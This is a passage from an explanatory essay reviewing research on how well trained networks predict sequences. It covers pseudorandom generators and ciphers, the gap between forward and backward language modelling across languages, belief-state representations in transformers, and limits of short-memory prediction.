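Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because their output does not directly reveal their internal state. One is the default generator in NumPy, a widely used library for scientific computing. In a small version, the state is a 16-bit number that changes by the multiply-and-add rule. To make each output, the generator shifts a copy of the state right by eight places, combines it with the original bit by bit, keeps the lower eight bits, and rotates them by an amount set by the state's top three bits. The output therefore has half as many bits as the state and does not directly show the short cycles of the state's low digits.

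In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained four-layer networks with up to about 50 million weights on several generators of this family. With 16-bit states, a network trained on one type of generator predicted sequences with new multipliers and increments almost perfectly after 128 outputs. A single network trained on all the types exceeded 90% accuracy after 512 outputs. When they kept only the top bit of each state of an unscrambled generator, a network still predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

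For the scrambled generator that Tao and Barkeshli studied most closely, the number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of the modulus, from 128 outputs for 2¹⁶ to 1,024 for 2²². An ideal predictor would need far fewer, since by Tao and Barkeshli's estimate about five outputs contain enough information to identify the multiplier, increment and starting state. Finding them by brute force would take about 3.75 × m^2.5 operations, or 10¹⁷ for a modulus of 2²², which would take several hours on a graphics card that does ten trillion operations a second. By their formula, the trained network needs only about 80 billion operations to process a whole sequence of 1,279 outputs. But training it took about 90 times as much computation as one brute-force search, not counting earlier training on smaller generators. After this one-time training, the network could predict any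 sequence from the same family.

Tao and Barkeshli say this goes beyond published attacks, which assume that the attacker knows the multiplier. But published attacks work on much larger generators. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state, and Bouillaguet and colleagues showed in 2020 that 64 outputs are enough to recover it, given the multiplier and at most 20,000 hours of processor time. If the square-root trend continued to that size, the method the network learned in training would need about 9 billion billion outputs, far more than the one mathematicians designed for the problem.

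Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, tested transformers on the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. They prove that a transformer with 17 layers can simulate it if the network may write out intermediate steps, so a solution exists within modest limits, but their evidence that training produces such a solution is weak. They report near-perfect accuracy only on the training data, which contained just 256 to 4,096 sequences, so the network may have memorised them. The Mersenne Twister calculates each number from those 227, 623 and 624 places back, so the 8-bit sequences, which were 256 numbers long, were too short to contain what is needed to predict the next number. In a separate prediction test, accuracy was 70% to 80% on outputs cut down to 8 or 12 bits. Li and Zeng give no baseline for comparison and say little about how they separated training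 from test data, so some test sequences may have overlapped with the training set.

### Ciphers and cryptographic generators

None of these generators is cryptographic. Permuted generators scramble their output partly to make it harder to predict, but Bouillaguet and colleagues still recovered the internal state of one. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographic generators, whose output should look random to every efficient test, to future work.

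Other researchers have tested whether networks can tell two kinds of data apart when encryption is involved. This is no harder than prediction, since a good predictor can be used to do it. *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026) reports accuracy indistinguishable from chance on three modern public-key methods, including a form of RSA. The same kind of network did well when the researchers misused a cipher on purpose. When they reused a value that should change with every message, encrypted blocks of zeros took only a few forms, which some networks recognised more than 99% of the time. The networks could evidently find some regularities, but their failures can't prove that a cipher is secure, since a different network or more training might succeed.

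*Neural Stringology Based Cryptanalysis of EChaCha20* (2026) reports 86% accuracy in telling the output of EChaCha20, a variant of a widely used cipher, from random strings. But in its results for different numbers of scrambling rounds, accuracy for the full cipher is only 54%, barely better than guessing. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and a claim to have detected patterns in the output of a working cipher would need much stronger evidence than the paper provides.

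### How size, data and training order moved the limit

The networks did best on tasks where a partial method improved their predictions. In a linear congruential generator, each binary digit that a network learns to copy improves its predictions, and the lowest digits are very easy, so the network can learn one digit at a time. Accuracy on the scrambled generators also jumped at powers of two, which suggests that traces of the digits' cycles survive the scrambling. The task with five-digit primes had few such steps, and the backward model learned only the easy ones.

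Networks with more layers and more attention heads can predict accurately after seeing fewer outputs. On the 16-bit scrambled generator, the larger networks were as accurate after 128 outputs as smaller ones were after 256. A one-layer network reached only 44% accuracy by the 512th output, compared with 0.4% for guessing. For the same number of weights, depth helped more than width, and the gains became small beyond 40 to 70 million weights.

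The variety of the training data determined whether the network learned a rule or memorised examples. Tao and Barkeshli found that about a million sequences, each with a different combination of multiplier and increment, were enough for the network to learn the 16-bit generator, which has more than 500 million possible combinations. As they added training sequences, the network became less accurate early in those sequences, because it could no longer recognise them individually, but more accurate later in new sequences.

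Training order made the largest difference. With a modulus of 2²⁰, a network that started from random weights predicted the 640th output with only 4% accuracy after 75,000 training steps. Tao and Barkeshli then started from a network already trained on a modulus of 2¹⁸. They at first drew 1% of the training sequences from that smaller generator and reduced the share to zero over 50,000 steps. With the same design and the same number of steps on the larger generator, this network reached 97% accuracy, so the 4% was well below the bounded optimum for a network of that size. The same procedure with more training steps reached 93% for a modulus of 2²².

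Earlier training probably helped because networks of different sizes developed similar internal codes. These codes grouped outputs by how many zeros they contained in binary and how many runs the zeros formed, counting a run that wraps around the end as one. Rotating the bits changes neither number, so the groups suit a generator that rotates its output. A network trained first on a smaller generator already had this grouping and could learn the rest sooner.

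The order of tokens within each text can also affect what a network learns. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure a bounded observer can extract from data. It reports that some orderings of the same data increase this measure and improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though the training loss is higher. A network trained to predict in the harder direction may therefore learn more despite its higher loss, although the backward model's attempts at factoring show no sign of this.

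A different training method has since raised the limit for factoring too. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to restore corrupted tokens instead of predicting the next one. Their system searches many candidate answers, and exact checks or further calculation can turn a promising candidate into a complete factorisation. It factored products of up to 68 bits. The previous record for methods that learn from examples was 56 bits, and the products that the backward model failed to factor had about 34. Accuracy depended on the amount of data, the size of the network and the computation spent on the search. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary factoring algorithms are more efficient. A laptop running one can factor a 68-bit number in a fraction of a second, while the RSA keys that protect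 internet traffic usually have at least 2,048 bits.

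## Forward and backward prediction of natural text

Even without knowing the entropy of natural text, researchers can sometimes show that a trained model falls short of the ideal. They train two identical networks on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. The entropy is the same in both directions, so it cancels when they compare the losses:

backward loss − forward loss = backward surplus − forward surplus.

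This difference is the forward-backward gap. If the backward model's loss is 0.02 nats higher than the forward model's, it exceeds the entropy by at least 0.02 nats, so the backward model cannot be an ideal predictor. The forward model's loss may also be far above the entropy, since the gap does not limit how far either loss can exceed it.

### Why ideal predictors tie

The chain rule can build up the probability of a text from either end. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who ran the experiment on products of primes, illustrate this with the 81 multiplications of one-digit numbers, written in the form 3 × 4 = 12, with a leading zero if the product has only one digit. An ideal forward predictor has a loss of ln 9, or 2.20 nats, on each factor and none on the product. An ideal backward predictor starts with the last digit. In 3 × 4 = 12, its loss on the 2 is 1.91 nats, because 12 of the 81 products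 end in 2. Four of those are 12 (2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3), so its loss on the 1 is 1.10 nats. The second factor could then be 2, 3, 4 or 6, so its loss on the 4 is 1.39 nats. The 3 is then certain and adds no loss. The total is 4.39 nats in both directions.

For 7 × 7 = 49, the backward predictor's loss falls on different digits. Only four of the 81 products end in 9, so its loss is 3.01 nats on the 9 and 1.39 on the 4. Both factors are then certain and add no loss. The total is again 4.39 nats, which is minus the logarithm of 1/81, the probability of each expression. Ideal forward and backward predictors therefore have the same total loss on every text, as well as on average.

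Ideal forward and backward predictors score equally only under the logarithmic penalty. If we counted wrong first guesses instead, the forward predictor would average 1.78 per multiplication and the backward predictor 2.05.

A poor predictor can also have the same high loss in both directions, as does a model that ignores the context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Equal losses would therefore show that the two surpluses were equal, but not that either was zero.

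### From Shannon's guessers to GPT-2

In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and also the previous one. He knew that the entropy was the same in both directions. Papadopoulos and colleagues recount that he found the backward task "subjectively much more difficult" for people, but their scores were "only slightly poorer". Such experiments usually count guesses, and a difference in that count need not mean a difference in surplus, as the multiplications show.

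For decades hardly anyone followed this up. Papadopoulos et al. mention three studies (Duchateau et al., 2002; Vinyals et al., 2016; Pfau et al., 2023) in which backward models did as well as forward ones or slightly better. None was designed to compare the two directions with everything else held equal.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used CC-100, a collection of web text in many languages, for their own comparison. They cut the text into stretches of 256 tokens and gave the forward and backward models the same stretches in the same order, reversing the tokens within each stretch for the backward model. Both models began each stretch with a start marker. Without one, the forward model would get no score for the first token and the backward model would get none for the last, so their totals would cover different tokens.

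The main networks were copies of GPT-2 Medium, with 405 million weights, and trained on about 27 billion tokens. On unseen English text, the forward model's loss was 2.880 nats per token and the backward model's was 2.902, or 0.76% higher. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a gap of 2.65%. These small per-token gaps add up, so over 256 tokens the forward model typically gave the English text a few hundred times the probability that the backward model did, and the French text more than 100 million times.

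The gap grew with the size of the network:

| Weights (millions) | English forward loss | English gap | French forward loss | French gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 4.599 | −0.33% | 4.525 | +0.15% |
| 13.7 | 4.064 | +0.10% | 3.964 | +0.63% |
| 22.0 | 3.799 | +0.11% | 3.683 | +1.49% |
| 55.6 | 3.416 | +0.26% | 3.293 | +1.64% |
| 162 | 3.081 | +0.49% | 2.979 | +2.07% |
| 405 | 2.880 | +0.76% | 2.788 | +2.65% |

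Some of this growth comes from expressing the gap as a percentage of a shrinking loss. But in French the gap also grew in nats, from 0.007 for the smallest network to 0.074 for the largest. Both models improved with size, but the forward model improved faster.

The English results for 13.7 million weights show that two poor predictors can tie. The forward and backward losses differ by only about 0.004 nats, but the forward model's loss is 1.18 nats higher than that of the largest network in the table.

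The gap also widened in both languages as Papadopoulos and colleagues lengthened the stretches of text from 16 to 512 tokens. They had expected this, because a predictor that sees only one neighbouring token needs only the frequencies of pairs, which are equally easy to learn in either direction. They infer that the gap depends on connections between distant parts of a text.

Recurrent networks, which don't use attention, showed a smaller gap than transformers. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs in three sizes each. In French the largest LSTM, with 101 million weights, had a gap of 0.66%, compared with 1.64% for a transformer about half its size. In English the smallest GRU and LSTM, like the smallest transformer, did slightly better backwards. English may therefore contain short-range patterns that are a little easier to learn in reverse, although the differences are tiny.

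### Other languages and possible artefacts

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all eleven languages they tried. For most languages, they stopped training GPT-2 Medium after as many tokens as one pass through the Greek text, which shortened the training for English and French.

| Language | Gap | Language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.61% | Arabic | +1.91% |
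| Turkish | +0.94% | Indonesian | +2.18% |
| Finnish | +1.07% | Hebrew | +2.37% |
| German | +1.46% | French | +2.40% |
| Tagalog | +1.48% | Greek | +2.40% |
| Vietnamese | +1.67% | | |

A network with 1.6 billion weights had a wider gap than GPT-2 Medium in German, Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, reaching 2.81% in Vietnamese. Arabic and Hebrew are written from right to left, but a forward model reads their tokens in spoken order, so the direction of the script should not matter. Tagalog, unlike English, usually puts the verb first, and Papadopoulos and colleagues take its gap as a sign that word order within sentences is not very important. They could not explain why the gap is about four times as large in French as in English.

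A tokeniser could in principle create a gap between forward and backward loss, because tokenisers are usually built by merging characters in forward text. To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues reversed the Greek and French text character by character, built new tokenisers from it, and again trained models in both directions. The loss was still lower in the normal reading direction, by about the same amount as before.

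Random variation between training runs is also too small to explain the results in most languages. Over four runs in Greek, the forward loss was 2.802 ± 0.005 nats and the backward loss was 2.871 ± 0.003 nats. If English runs vary as much, GPT-2 Medium's gap of 0.022 nats is several times larger than the noise, but the gaps of 0.004 nats for the two next-to-smallest networks are not. A second pass through the Greek text left the gap almost unchanged.

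### Neuroscience papers forwards, backwards and shuffled

Scientific articles also show a gap between forward and backward prediction, but it makes no clear difference to what the models can do. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, some on the original text and some on text reversed character by character. They tested the models on BrainBench, which pairs each of 200 published abstracts with a version in which neuroscientists changed the result. A model picks the version to which it assigns the higher probability. The backward models scored slightly higher than the forward ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the largest models in both directions beat human experts.

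The backward models had higher perplexity at every size. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, so a loss of 2.88 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 18, the same uncertainty as an even choice among 18 tokens. But the forward and backward perplexities are not strictly comparable, because the models used different tokenisers. If one tokeniser cuts a passage into 100 tokens and another cuts it into 105, the same total loss gives two different averages per token.

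The same three researchers and Xinyi Xu fixed this problem in a follow-up, *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They proved from the chain rule that ideal predictors score equally well in any fixed token order, including a shuffled one. They then trained 27 GPT-2 models on the neuroscience papers, three for each combination of size and order, all with the same tokeniser and a start marker. For the shuffled order, they rearranged every stretch of 1,024 tokens in the same way.

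Forward and backward perplexities correlated almost perfectly across passages, but the forward models' perplexities were consistently slightly lower. The gap grew with model size. Its average was 0.19 times its standard deviation across passages for models with 124 million weights and 0.67 times for models with 774 million. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the forward model did better on about 58% of passages at the smallest size and 75% at the largest. Forward and backward models again did not differ significantly on BrainBench.

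The shuffled models did much worse than either, although shuffling wouldn't hurt an ideal predictor. To predict a token from fragments scattered around it, an ideal predictor would have to weigh every way of filling the gaps. A network may be unable to approximate this, or may fail to learn it. Either way, the networks fell far short of the ideal on shuffled neuroscience papers, which involve no cryptography.

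Luo and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including the work on CC-100, for departing from the conditions of the proof. They object to retraining the tokeniser on reversed text, because that changes the tokens. This is a fair criticism of their own 2024 study. But Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained the tokeniser only as a check, and in that check they compared forward and backward models that shared the new tokeniser. Their main experiments used one forward tokeniser for both directions, as the 2025 study recommends. (The 2025 study also says that the prime-number experiment did not strictly reverse the tokens, which doesn't match the published description of that experiment.)

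### Larger models

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained much larger backward models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, on 435 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. For comparison, they trained forward models with the same design, tokeniser and data. Their published curves show that the backward models' training loss fell more slowly and ended higher. They don't give the final losses, so their result shows that the gap has the same direction in models of up to 7 billion weights, but doesn't measure its size.

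The 7-billion-weight backward model did worse than the forward model on all nine benchmarks that Yin and colleagues report. It solved 2 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, while the forward model solved 22. On questions from TriviaQA it got 39% right, compared with 57%. These comparisons are less reliable than the losses. On yes-or-no questions the backward model scored 38%, worse than guessing at random, although the smaller backward model had scored 61% on the same test. That drop suggests the test didn't suit the model. Yin and colleagues reversed the tokens of each question and answer for the backward model, but they acknowledge that tests built for forward models may understate what it can do.

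Yin and colleagues explain the higher loss of backward prediction by arguing that the words before a token are on average more informative about it than the words after it. This contradicts the chain rule, which they state themselves. Adding up the uncertainty about each token given everything before it gives the entropy of the whole text, and so does adding up the uncertainty about each token given everything after it, so the two averages must be equal. A particular token may be easier to predict from one side, but other tokens have to make up the difference. In 3 × 4 = 12, for example, the 12 is determined by what comes before it, and the 3 by what comes after it. A correct explanation must concern how hard it is to compute or learn the probabilities.

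Yin and colleagues also used a backward model, fine-tuned on mathematics, to check forward models' solutions. For each of 64 proposed solutions to a problem, the backward model estimated how probable the question was given the solution, and Yin and colleagues combined this with the forward model's probability. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, this raised one forward model's score from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems out of 30. An ideal forward predictor already determines all the backward probabilities through Bayes' theorem, so an ideal backward model would add no information. But the improvement isn't good evidence that the models depart from the ideal, because, as Yin and colleagues show, the combined score penalises solutions that would be probable whatever the question was, which could help even if both models were ideal.

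Studies of "impossible languages", which linguists make by scrambling a real language according to a rule, also compare ordinary text with reversed text. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports experiments with a small GPT-2 on a collection of about 100 million words. The model's performance on reversed text differed most from its performance on ordinary text. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models nearly close this gap. For Qwen2.5-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, the perplexity gap for reversed text was below 3%.

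This gap may be no smaller than the one in the earlier work. A difference of 3% in perplexity is about 0.03 nats of loss, while the English gap of 0.76% in loss is 0.022 nats, or 2.2% in perplexity. The gap for reversed text shrank with model size in *Scaling Makes It Possible* but grew in the studies of web text and neuroscience papers, so we can't confidently extrapolate either trend to the largest models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* also found that the gap grew with size when the words came in a random order. Unlike reversal, random shuffling adds entropy that no model can remove, and this extra entropy should show more clearly in better models.

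### The claim that training is blind to direction

Sahasrabudhe (2025) claims in *Reversal Invariance* that next-token training is "direction-blind" and predicts that matched forward and backward runs will have indistinguishable learning curves. He offers no experiments. The entropies are equal in both directions, but this doesn't imply equal learning curves, because two networks can start equally far from the same minimum loss and approach it at different rates.

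To prove the theorem behind the prediction, Sahasrabudhe reverses both the text and the transformer's causal mask, which hides the tokens the model has yet to predict. For the text "the cat sat", the resulting network still predicts "sat" from "the" and "cat", as an ordinary forward model does, so its loss is the same. Only the order in which the words are stored changes. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary backward model, which keeps the original mask and has to predict earlier words from later ones, such as "cat" from "sat".

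Sahasrabudhe also notes that English is statistically irreversible, since the probability of a text differs greatly from that of its reversal. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) describes a way to measure this by giving reversed text to an ordinary forward model. "This is a book" becomes "book a is This", which is extremely improbable under a model trained on natural language. This irreversibility is different from the gap between forward and backward prediction. A source that prints "abcabcabc" forever is as irreversible as a source can be, because it never prints "cbacba", but its letters are easy to predict in either direction.

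### Why forward prediction might be easier

Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish two ways a gap can arise. A network of a given size may be unable to represent the backward probabilities as well as the forward ones, in which case the lowest loss it can reach is higher in the backward direction. Or it may be able to represent both equally well, but the backward ones may be harder to learn, in which case only the trained model's loss is higher.

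Their own explanation starts with texts that consist of a random string of bits x followed by a string y that x determines. Each bit of y records whether the number of 1s in certain positions of x is odd or even. If each bit of y depends on only a few bits of x, the rule is sparse. The reverse rule, which recovers x from y, is usually less sparse. Suppose x has 25 bits, the first bit of y copies the first bit of x, and every later bit of y records whether the corresponding bit of x differs from the one before it. Each bit of y then depends on at most two bits of x. But a backward model reads y first and must then predict the last bit of x, which is 1 exactly when y contains an odd number of 1s. A network that uses only 24 of the 25 bits of y does no better than guessing.

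This backward task isn't computationally hard, since a small program can do it by keeping a running tally. Once the last bit of x is known, each remaining bit follows from two known bits. But partly correct versions of the program don't lower the loss, so gradient descent has no signal to follow toward it, as with the source whose final bit depends on secret positions.

To test the idea, Papadopoulos and colleagues generated random sparse rules for strings of 30 bits and confirmed that the reverse rules were on average much denser. They then trained GPT models on texts with 25-bit strings and found that the models generally ended with a lower loss when the rule was sparser. For some rules, the results varied widely between runs because a network either learned everything or got stuck just short of a perfect solution.

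In another experiment, they trained a forward and a backward model on 20-bit strings until both had learned the rule almost perfectly. The backward model took much longer because it spent most of the time stuck on a single bit. They then changed two, four or six entries in the rule and trained both models for 400 more steps.

| Changes to the rule | Forward loss | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 0.353 ± 0.008 |
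| 4 | 0.354 ± 0.007 | 0.371 ± 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.367 ± 0.014 | 0.387 ± 0.013 |

The forward model adapted faster, although with two changes the difference was within the margin of error. A change that is sparse in the forward direction is usually less sparse in the backward direction, so the backward model had more to learn.

Papadopoulos and colleagues move from bit strings to human language by imagining three speakers of the same language. Alice and Bob are humans who predict forwards, and Carol is an alien who predicts backwards. Alice wants to teach Bob a new version of the language by giving him examples, and she succeeds only if the change is sparse for a forward predictor. The same change will usually be less sparse for Carol, so she will find it harder to learn. If something were easier to learn in reverse, speakers would benefit from saying it in the other order. Over many generations,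 a language would therefore accumulate features that suit forward predictors.

The experiments show that the mechanism works for strings of bits. Nobody has shown that it operates in English, for which there is no agreed measure of sparsity. The explanation also doesn't account for why French should have a larger gap. Evidence from sequences that no listener shaped, such as DNA, would make the explanation easier to judge. Papadopoulos and colleagues list DNA, computer code and images among the cases still to test.

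Another explanation is that writers tend to put causes before effects. Papadopoulos and colleagues relate this to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of earlier variables and some independent noise. Reversing the order may make the functions more complicated even though the total entropy is unchanged. On this view, a story is easier to continue than to trace back because the rules for what happens next are simpler. But news reports begin with the outcome, and scientific abstracts give the finding before the paper describes the experiment. If causal order produced the gap, such texts should have a smaller one. According to Luo and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues found that the difference between directions was inconsistent across kinds of text, which is at least compatible with this.

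Luo and colleagues point to positional bias, a tendency of attention heads to favour tokens at certain distances. Their forward and backward models both attended most strongly to the nearest and most distant tokens, while the shuffled models spread their attention more evenly, especially in the early and middle layers. Positional bias may help explain why shuffling harms prediction so much, since shuffling separates related words. It is a less convincing explanation for the forward-backward gap, because reversal leaves the distance between any two words unchanged and the forward and backward models had similar biases. The recurrent networks that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained have no attention, but the larger ones still had a gap. Positional bias could enlarge a difference that is already in the text, but on its own it doesn't explain why forward prediction works better.

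The remaining explanation is that some computations are easier to do than to reverse. Natural text contains the results of such computations, including solved equations and program output, and the experiment with primes shows that such material can produce a large gap. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that reversing a random logic circuit with few gates will often be hard for a similar reason. But they leave open whether the gap in natural language arises because a backward model can't represent some probabilities or only because they are harder to learn.

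### How large the obstacle is

The gap on natural text shows that the models depart from ideal prediction, but it is not evidence of cryptographic hardness. The bit strings produce a gap without any hard computation, and the size of the natural gap also suggests an ordinary obstacle. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that every backward model had a lower loss than the next smaller forward model. Increasing the weights from 162 million to 405 million lowered the backward loss in English by 0.19 nats, nearly nine times the gap. If the loss kept falling at that rate, a backward network would need about 10% more weights to match the forward one in English and about 50% more in French. A strong hash function is designed so that no such increase would help.

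This estimate applies to the average loss, so it can't rule out a few passages that no practical network could predict backwards. Like hashed passwords, such passages would hardly change the average over all of CC-100, so we couldn't detect them from the measured gap.

The forward models had the lower loss in all eleven languages. In Yudkowsky's examples, the product comes before its factors and the hash before the password, so a backward model would have the advantage. If text like this made up much of the internet, the backward models would have had the lower loss instead.

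## Whether good prediction requires recovering hidden causes

Two models can have the same loss but make their predictions in quite different ways. Sutskever's remark that text is a shadow of the processes behind it is a claim about how a good predictor works. In the unfinished medical report, the next word is "elevated" or "normal", depending on the patient's ammonia level. Suppose that 70% of patients described this way have liver failure, which raises ammonia, and the other 30% are withdrawing from alcohol, which doesn't.

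If an earlier detail settles the diagnosis, a predictor could recover the actual cause and give the right word a probability of nearly 100%. If nothing settles it, the predictor could keep a probability for each of the two illnesses, which makes "elevated" 70% likely. Or it could use a shortcut and represent no illness, having learned only that "elevated" follows this kind of wording 70% of the time. The shortcut predicts that one word equally well. But when the report goes on to describe the treatment, a predictor that has kept track of the illnesses has an advantage, because it can use the ammonia result to predict which drugs the doctor gave.

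### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose somebody keeps tossing a coin and writing down the results. They have two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and after each toss they swap coins with a probability of 10%. The text never shows which coin is in use. An ideal predictor starts with a 50% probability for the biased coin. If the first toss is heads, Bayes' theorem raises this to

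(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%,

and the chance of a swap brings it down to 61%. The predictor therefore gives heads a probability of about 75% on the next toss. A second head would raise its belief in the biased coin to 69%, and a tail would lower it to 29%.

The source is always in one of two states, but the predictor's belief can take infinitely many values. Prediction is therefore more complicated than generation here, even without cryptography.

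Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs inside trained transformers. Their first source had three hidden states and three tokens. For every possible input, they calculated the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the three hidden states. These add up to 1, so each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this source, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They used linear regression to estimate the beliefs from weighted sums of the network's activations, the 64 numbers it computes at each token, and the estimates closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which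 input, the fractal disappeared.

For that source, inputs with similar beliefs also have similar next-token probabilities, so the network might have been storing only the probabilities. But different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. Suppose a source endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and a predictor starts reading at an unknown point. If it reads 01, the next token must be the random bit. If it reads 10, the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 01, the token after next is certain to be 0, whereas after 10 it is a 1 three times in four. A predictor that didn't distinguish the two cases could still predict the next token perfectly well, but would be worse at predicting the one after it.

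The second source that Shai and colleagues tested has this property. It prints two random bits, then a third bit that records whether they differ, and starts again. An ideal observer can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give identical next-token probabilities. In the trained network, the distances between the codes for inputs closely followed the distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95. For the distances between next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens.

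A recurrent network with the lowest possible loss has to keep any distinction that will become relevant later, since it can't look back at earlier tokens. A transformer can reread the text, so it could in principle work out the distinction when needed. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second source perfectly, although linear regression can't find the beliefs in it. A perfect predictor could therefore do without linearly readable beliefs, even though gradient descent tended to produce them on these sources. The experiments covered sources with three to five hidden states and did not test whether the networks used the beliefs to predict. Natural text would have far more hidden states than a network has activations, so the network would have to compress any beliefs.

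Learning to predict text also can't single out one hidden cause, because infinitely many mechanisms can produce exactly the same distribution of text. For example, a person swapping coins and a computer program simulating that person would write the same strings of heads and tails, so a model that represents the right one gets no lower loss than a model that represents the other.

Transformers also can't easily update beliefs in the ideal way. Bayesian updating goes through the tosses in order, each new belief depending on the last, whereas an attention head reads all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what it takes from each. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained transformers carry out a partial, parallel form of Bayesian updating. Its equations, which modify the ideal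 ones to fit the limits of attention, predict details of the trained networks, including how strongly the heads attend to each position.

The coin example shows why the limits matter. A crude parallel method would work out how far each toss, taken alone, shifts the belief in the biased coin, and add up the shifts. After two heads it would give 71%, close to the true figure of 69%. After ten heads it would give 101% instead of 80%, so the rest of the network would have to correct the sum. We should expect a bounded predictor to contain the best approximation to the ideal belief that its architecture allows.

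### Facts that no training example states

Sometimes a model does identify the actual cause. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on statements about places with names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave only the distance or direction from the place to a known city, for instance 16,900 km to Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures. They then asked the model which city the place was, which country it was in and what people there commonly ate. The model picked out Paris and answered the related questions much more accurately than the baseline, without writing out any reasoning.

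In other tasks, models trained on the results of single coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write the function relating them in a line of Python or compute its inverse. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins' biases when they put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. The inference therefore seems to have happened during training, as gradient descent adjusted the weights.

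A predictor that had only memorised the distance to each known city would have had to guess for any other city. The fine-tuned models' average error for distant cities was 283 km. Linking "City 50337" to Paris gives all the distances at once, and GPT-3.5 already had a lot of information about Paris from its original training, which probably made recovering the cause unusually easy. The experiment doesn't show that a network would form the idea of a city from distances alone.

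The recovery was also incomplete. Errors grew for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden place, although a model that fully used its own answer should have given these distances accurately too. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble giving distances shorter than any in the fine-tuning data. On the number task, the model never learned some of the functions.

### How far a short memory goes

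A predictor can also come close to the ideal on average without tracking hidden states at all. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove this for predictors that see only the last ℓ tokens. Let I be the information that the past carries about the future, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the whole past lowers the ideal loss on the whole future. Then the best predictor with a window of ℓ tokens has

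average surplus per token ≤ I / ℓ.

To see why, take a source whose statistics don't change over time and cut its text at some point. Let a predictor that sees only the text after the cut predict the next ℓ tokens one at a time, seeing each token after predicting it. Losing the earlier text raises its total loss on those tokens by at most I bits. For each prediction it has fewer than ℓ tokens to use, so a predictor that always sees the last ℓ tokens would do at least as well on average. The second predictor's extra loss over ℓ tokens is therefore also at most I bits.

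If a source has n hidden states, I is at most log₂ n. A source with 1,024 states can carry at most 10 bits from past to future, so a window of 100 tokens is enough to get within 0.1 bits per token of the ideal, however far back the dependencies reach. For example, a source might repeat the same irregular string of 1,024 bits forever, so that every bit depends on one more than a thousand places earlier. The last twenty or so bits will usually show the current position in the string, and a table of what followed those bits before will give the next one.

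The drawback is the size of the table, since two symbols and a window of 100 tokens give 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts. A learner with unlimited computation could work out the hidden process from far less text, an amount roughly proportional to the number of probabilities that define the process. But Sharan and colleagues prove that for some sources with large alphabets, every efficient learner needs about as much text as the table does, assuming that a certain class of logical puzzles is hard. For small alphabets, they get a similar result from the difficulty of learning secret positions from noisy data. In those cases, recovering the simple hidden process would help, but no efficient learner can do it from a reasonable amount of text.

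When the hidden process is small, a learner can do much better than the table. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, describe an efficient method for processes with a bounded number of states and symbols. After N tokens, its expected surplus is proportional to log N / N, whereas the earlier guarantee from the short-memory approach shrank only as 1 / log N. For a million tokens, ignoring constants, these are about 0.00001 and 0.07.

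Sharan and colleagues see their theorem partly as a criticism of average loss. They argue that a short window can't contain the main point of a long story, yet a predictor with such a window can score nearly as well as one that follows the plot. Suppose a detective novel of 100,000 tokens finally names one of eight equally likely suspects. Working out the murderer would reduce the loss by 3 bits at that point, or 0.00003 bits per token over the whole novel. Sharan and colleagues propose giving more weight to rarer words, or scoring a model only at chosen points. Developers who train on the plain average do neither, although a model that reads many detective novels will get this small reduction each time it works out the murderer.

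### Orbits without forces

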